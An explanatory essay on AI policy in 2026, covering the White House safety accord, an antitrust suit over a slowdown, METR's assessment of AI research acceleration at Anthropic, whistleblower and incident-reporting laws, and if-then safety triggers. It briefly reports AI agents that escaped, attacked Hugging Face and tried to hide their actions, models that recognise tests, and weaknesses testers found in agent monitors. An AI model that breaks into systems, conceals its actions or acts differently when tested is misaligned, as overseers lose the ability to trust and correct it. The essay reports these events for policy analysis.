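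In the poll about whether AI would destroy humanity, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Kamala Harris voters said that it was "almost certain to happen". Yet AI ranked only 22nd among the issues voters considered most important, and someone who was almost certain that AI would destroy humanity would surely rank it higher. Many respondents were probably expressing unease, or doubted that any politician could do much about AI. The polls do show that Trump was wrong to describe the opposition as partisan. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) cites a poll in which 47% of Republicans opposed data centres, though people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or their electricity bill without fearing AI.

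Some Republicans in close races distanced themselves from the president. Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development of AI". According to Basu, people inside the companies feared that warnings would come to be seen as opposition to Trump, and that voters would then judge the warnings by party rather than by evidence.

### The accord, the lawsuit and the Paris Call

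Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump brought the heads of the leading companies to the White House to sign a 308-word safety agreement, which he called "almost a constitution". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary commitment by six companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the commitments covered protection against AI entering systems it should not, the failure that had come to light in July. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the framework's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports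 that the White House was considering whether to make the framework legally binding.

The accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will be in place a month before there are agreed standards to check the companies against. Robinson said the accord was "no substitute for hard law", and pointed out that companies now produced new generations of models within weeks.

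Sacks had told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. On 18 September, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

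Antitrust law forbids competitors from jointly limiting what they produce, because customers usually pay more and get less as a result. A joint slowdown could have that effect, whatever its purpose. But the plaintiffs would have to show that there was an agreement, and several executives can say in public that slower progress would be wise without having agreed to anything. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could specify which conversations about safety are lawful without giving companies general permission to coordinate. Until regulators provide it, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the cooperation the companies say they need.

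On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

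By then Amodei was asking for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development completely. He still considered a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

Two Axios columns that month, "AI 2027: The reckoning" on 22 November and "When reality shouts" on 24 November, returned to the question of belief. The second urged readers to believe the companies before an attack proved them right. The advice not to wait is sensible, because a large attack would be a terrible way to settle the argument, but the advice to believe the companies is less sensible, because their many claims have very different amounts of evidence behind them. Nobody has to accept all of those claims to support an independent audit. A reader who thinks Amodei's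 forecast has a 5% chance of being right may have enough reason to want one.

### Which warnings events have borne out

Trump's claim that limits on AI would let China overtake the United States is also an early warning, and the same test applies to it.

| Warning | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI agents will break rules and attack systems without being asked | Borne out in July, with little damage |
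| AI will speed up AI research | Borne out in part, though nobody knows how far it will go |
| Models will recognise tests, which makes the tests less reliable | Borne out by company tests and first-hand accounts |
| Competition will make companies cut corners on safety | Disputed; Coxon expected it but had not seen it at Anthropic |
| A swarm of agents could take over the internet | Untested; Amodei's period runs from March to September 2027 |
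| Limits on AI will let China overtake the United States | Untested; the United States has imposed no general limit |
| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Untested, and nobody could confirm it in time to act |

The warnings confirmed so far concern what AI systems can do and how they misbehave in tests, while those still untested concern large-scale harm. This is partly what one would expect even if the larger warnings were sound, because small failures come before large ones, but it would also happen if they were false and the small failures never grew into anything worse. The July attack therefore makes a larger disaster seem more likely than it did in June, but estimating how much more likely requires some account of what would turn an attack like this into a larger disaster.

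The public responded to Coxon's September posts even though Amodei and others had been telling Axios much the same thing for years, and the facts of the Hugging Face attack had been public for weeks. This time the warning came from someone who had given something up, and it came when the attack had already alarmed Congress and an election was near.

The government's response is harder to explain by a single cause. Mythos Preview's demonstration of hacking ability had led to an executive order within eight weeks. The July attack was arguably more worrying, since no human attacker had directed it, yet the president publicly dismissed the danger two months later. Hacking by foreigners fitted the administration's existing concern with China, while agents that escaped from an American company did not. Public alarm and the summer's incidents best explain why there was an accord, particularly its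 promise to keep AI out of systems it should not enter. But the accord imposed no penalties and no limit on speed, and it let the companies keep building while the White House kept promoting data centres, which is best explained by the interests of both.

The July statement relied entirely on argument and did not mention the incidents. Its signatories wanted an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The closest thing Washington had begun by November was a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

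## Making inside evidence visible and agreeing on triggers, 2023 to 2026

The employees who signed the July statement gave no evidence that their companies were close to automating AI research. The companies hold most of the evidence that could settle the question, including the test scores of unreleased models and records of how much work researchers hand over to AI. Employees have usually agreed to keep this information confidential, and a company that publishes it may help its rivals. The Wright brothers hid their aeroplane for a similar reason.

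Unreleased models matter because a company can use one in its own research long before anyone outside can test it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. The unreleased models' scores make a lasting acceleration seem more likely.

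### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 METR saw some of this evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the evaluators neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models themselves.

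The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as how much tasks vary in difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

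Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team said that a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

METR also tried to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the rate of progress is 1.9 times the old one, AI would explain 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would alone have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one.

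Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

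Earlier redactions had mattered less. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report with five redactions in March 2026 and judged that publishing the missing passages would have done the company some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. But with automated AI research, evidence of danger is often also a trade secret, because an explanation of why research is going faster may also help a rival speed up.

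METR's word still deserves considerable weight. It criticised the redactions even though it knew it might lose access to companies in future as a result. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work. But Anthropic had some control over the questions as well as the evidence. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

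### How close AI research is to automation

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined three claims behind the July statement: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that governments should prepare ways to pace it. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation. It thought the other two claims relied more on qualitative arguments but were serious enough to justify some preparation.

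IFP separates software engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment, from research taste, which is knowing what experiments are worth running. The evidence is stronger for engineering. The length of software task that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months, and Anthropic's models now outperform people at speeding up model training when both have the same fixed time. For taste, a study by Anthropic found that its models improved performance by 97% on an open problem in AI safety, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar five to seven days. That is a large difference, but the study covered only one problem and two people.

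It is harder to tell whether this help speeds up AI progress as a whole. IFP noted that, as of August, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration, although Anthropic's own tests did. METR's later assessment makes it more likely that progress at Anthropic has accelerated. Other measures give much larger numbers, mainly because they measure something else.

| What people measured at Anthropic | Result | Why AI progress may be slower than this suggests |
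|---|---|---|
| Code added per day in spring 2026, against 2021–24 | 8 times as much | Coding is only part of research, and the extra code may be worth less |
| Staff's own estimates of their speed, October 2026 | About 12 times as fast | Staff voted informally with emoji, and experiments still have to wait for computing power |
| Score on the capability index since October 2025 | Rising 1.9 times as fast | The index covers only tasks that are easy to grade |

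Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, calculated from the first figure that the company's researchers must be more than twice as productive overall if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. A reader objected that AI may let people test more product ideas without increasing the share that are good. Controlled trials would be better evidence, but METR (2026) considered its own trials of software developers unreliable by February 2026, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

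*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how researchers could be about ten times as fast while AI progress only doubles. Progress comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better algorithms. If each used to contribute 1 unit a year and AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must contribute 3 units to double the total from 2 to 4. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, if that computing power stays the same, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of researchers' labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find, which raises her rough estimate to ten. She says the true figure could be much higher or lower, so her estimate's closeness to the staff's emoji votes may be a coincidence.

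The pace of future progress depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, calculates that simple extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. IFP thinks even full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, because data could run short or skills learned on gradable tasks may not transfer to messier ones. The published evidence is too weak to rule out either outcome, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which bears directly on the question.

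### The "right to warn"

Employees could reveal some of this evidence if they were free to speak. In May 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", had refused to sign. In June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

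The signatories asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to allow open discussion of them, and to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who made confidential information about a risk public after those channels had failed. They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

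California's SB 53 fills part of this gap. According to IFP, it can protect an employee who reasonably believes that a company's work on automated research creates a catastrophic danger, even if the work is legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would protect people who report AI security flaws or dangers to public safety.

Such laws cost little to run, though a mistaken or malicious employee could expose valuable secrets. They help most when one person holds a decisive document, but a danger may exist without any such document. Jacob Coxon, for example, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had no hidden test result to reveal. Anonymity also offers little protection if only five people saw a test result, and an employee who sues over a dismissal may wait years for a ruling.

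### Incident reports and outside assessors

A duty to report incidents doesn't depend on one employee's courage, but the law has to cover the right incidents. IFP points out that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose July's attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress that month, would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those from internal use. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would also require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research, so officials could get a warning before anything had gone wrong.

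Incident reporting mainly adds administrative work, though a vague definition of an incident could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Companies can also report only the incidents they notice, and in July OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing. Severe penalties for incidents would give companies another reason not to look for them.

Outside assessors can look for problems that a company has missed or would rather not find. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team the kind of access an employee has. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to study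 the details and share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Outside testers can find a lot in a short time. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises, published in 2026, in which testers found new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. But few people have the necessary skills, and each person given access adds to the risk of leaks.

The terms of access also affect what the public learns. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, though it removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This is an improvement, because readers at least know that evidence is missing. But METR still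 needed Anthropic's consent, which a regulator with legal power to inspect would not need. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and wants it to be able to place staff inside companies.

### Public evidence or confidential reports

Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives three reasons why assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible. First, companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. Second, publication would let independent scientists help set safety standards, and they have less to gain from speed than the companies' employees do. Third, outsiders could judge the assessors, so a company could not easily hire a friendly one and announce that everything was fine.

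Confidential reports would let a regulator see trade secrets without exposing them to rivals or to China, and compare figures that companies would never share with one another. The FRONTIER Act would require periodic confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from models in internal use. But officials may do nothing with a report, and nobody outside will know. Lyman Briggs locked the British findings on the atomic bomb in his safe, and an official today could do the same with a file on automated research. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full METR report, which would give at least a second group of officials the chance to act.

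IFP wants companies to voluntarily publish indicators of automation, such as how often people review AI's work and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. It would keep mandatory publication for safety policies and similar documents, and have companies share some particularly sensitive details only with the government. IFP argues that leading companies in the United States and China probably know most of the general technical facts already. That weakens the argument for secrecy, although IFP had not seen what Anthropic later redacted from METR's assessment.

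A company can disclose some of the most useful facts while revealing very little to rivals. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A rival could not have copied any method from that number, but a reader would have understood that the company was very close to two and unsure whether it was above or below it.

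### If-then commitments

People who see the same evidence may still disagree about what to do. In September 2023 METR described "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic adopted the first one that month. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, where his wife is president, set out the general idea a year later in "If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction", a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company would first have to prevent users from getting that help and thieves from copying the model.

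A pre-agreed trigger is an observable result that the parties agree will lead to a stated action. Someone who doubts that a capability will ever arrive can accept such a promise, because they expect never to have to act on it. This also makes the promise easy to give insincerely. A company may sign because the action seems far off, then reconsider when it has to act.

Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to change the world at very different speeds, have publicly discussed what evidence would justify a pause. Their recent work suggests that they would have trouble agreeing on a measure. Cotra looks at how fast AI capabilities are improving, and she thinks Anthropic has already passed an important threshold on that measure. Narayanan looks at whether AI agents can do open-ended research by themselves, which they failed to do in his team's first tests. A pause tied to her measure might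 therefore have begun by now, while one tied to his would not have. They might find it easier to agree on two triggers. Faster progress could lead to compulsory outside assessment, which is inexpensive, and successful independent research could lead to a slowdown.

### A trigger with enough lead time

Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build and the capability it protects against is 9 months away. If a company starts building today, people will be unprotected for 3 months, but if it waits until somebody demonstrates the capability, they will be unprotected for 12. To leave no gap, the trigger must be a weaker sign that appears at least 12 months before the capability does.

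One possible sign is the length of software task that AI can complete, measured in human working time. Suppose experts agree that a model able to finish 160-hour tasks would need the safeguard, and that testing the model and reaching a decision takes two months. The trigger then has to come 14 months in advance. If the task length doubles every seven months, 14 months is two doublings, so the trigger would be set at 40-hour tasks. Once an outside assessor confirmed that a model had reached that level, the company would start building the safeguard, and it would have to hold back any 160-hour model until the safeguard was ready.

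A trigger based on past progress fires too late if progress speeds up. With the same invented figures, this is what happens if the task length starts doubling twice as fast:

| Trigger | Safeguard if tasks double every 7 months | Safeguard if tasks double every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 160 hours, the dangerous level itself | 14 months late | 14 months late |
| 40 hours | On time | 7 months late |
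| 10 hours | 14 months early | On time |

The 10-hour trigger is safer, but a company may pay for the safeguard more than a year before anyone needs it. Because a false alarm is expensive, the company could begin with the design and the slowest parts, and commit the rest of the money later. It could instead act when the capability is less than 14 months away at the latest measured rate. This rule adjusts if progress speeds up or slows down, but it brings back the arguments over forecasts that a trigger is supposed to avoid.

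Any measure can also stop working. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models score so close to the maximum that further progress hardly shows. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The parties therefore need to agree in advance what happens if nobody can trust the measure. Otherwise, a company can treat the lack of a result as permission to continue.

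### What companies did as their thresholds approached

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for automated research. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

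Counting expected acceleration clearly departs from the seeing-is-believing standard, since the company could act before the doubling had happened. Cotra thinks it had already happened. The policy's wording leaves room for both opinions. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period, while the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate. If that rate was 1.2 times the average, METR's estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The uncorrected 1.9 is also slightly below two, but its confidence interval extends well above two. A trigger therefore needs its own evidence standard. This one would have fired under a rule requiring only that the interval include two, but not under a rule requiring the whole interval to be above two.

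Companies have also judged their own results. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey. METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

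Companies have kept some of their commitments. Anthropic added its promised safeguards against biological weapons to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI took a similar step two months later. Cotra reports that after the incidents of summer 2026 both companies said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety.

AI companies have also loosened commitments as they came closer to having to act on them. Days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security requirement so that it no longer covered some employees who already had access to the systems holding the model. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, arguing that stopping would not help if others continued.

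The change to the threshold for automated research is harder to judge. Anthropic's 2024 policy compared progress with the average pace between early 2018 and early 2024. The new threshold uses the fastest sustained rate, which is probably a more demanding comparison, so it may be harder to reach. It may also be a better test, because ordinary fluctuations are less likely to trigger it. A company that changes a threshold when it is close to reaching it should publish whether its latest results would meet the old and new versions, so that outsiders can judge whether the change improved the test or just avoided the consequences of meeting it.

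Writing triggers into law would make them harder to weaken, but also make a badly chosen measure harder to replace. IFP suggests an intermediate step, in which CAISI would draft thresholds and responses with companies and outside experts before anyone had to follow them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to move researchers and computing power from automated research to safety work or to useful applications of existing AI. IFP says the evidence does not yet justify putting such a plan into effect. The White House accord of September sets no level of automation at which companies would have to slow down.
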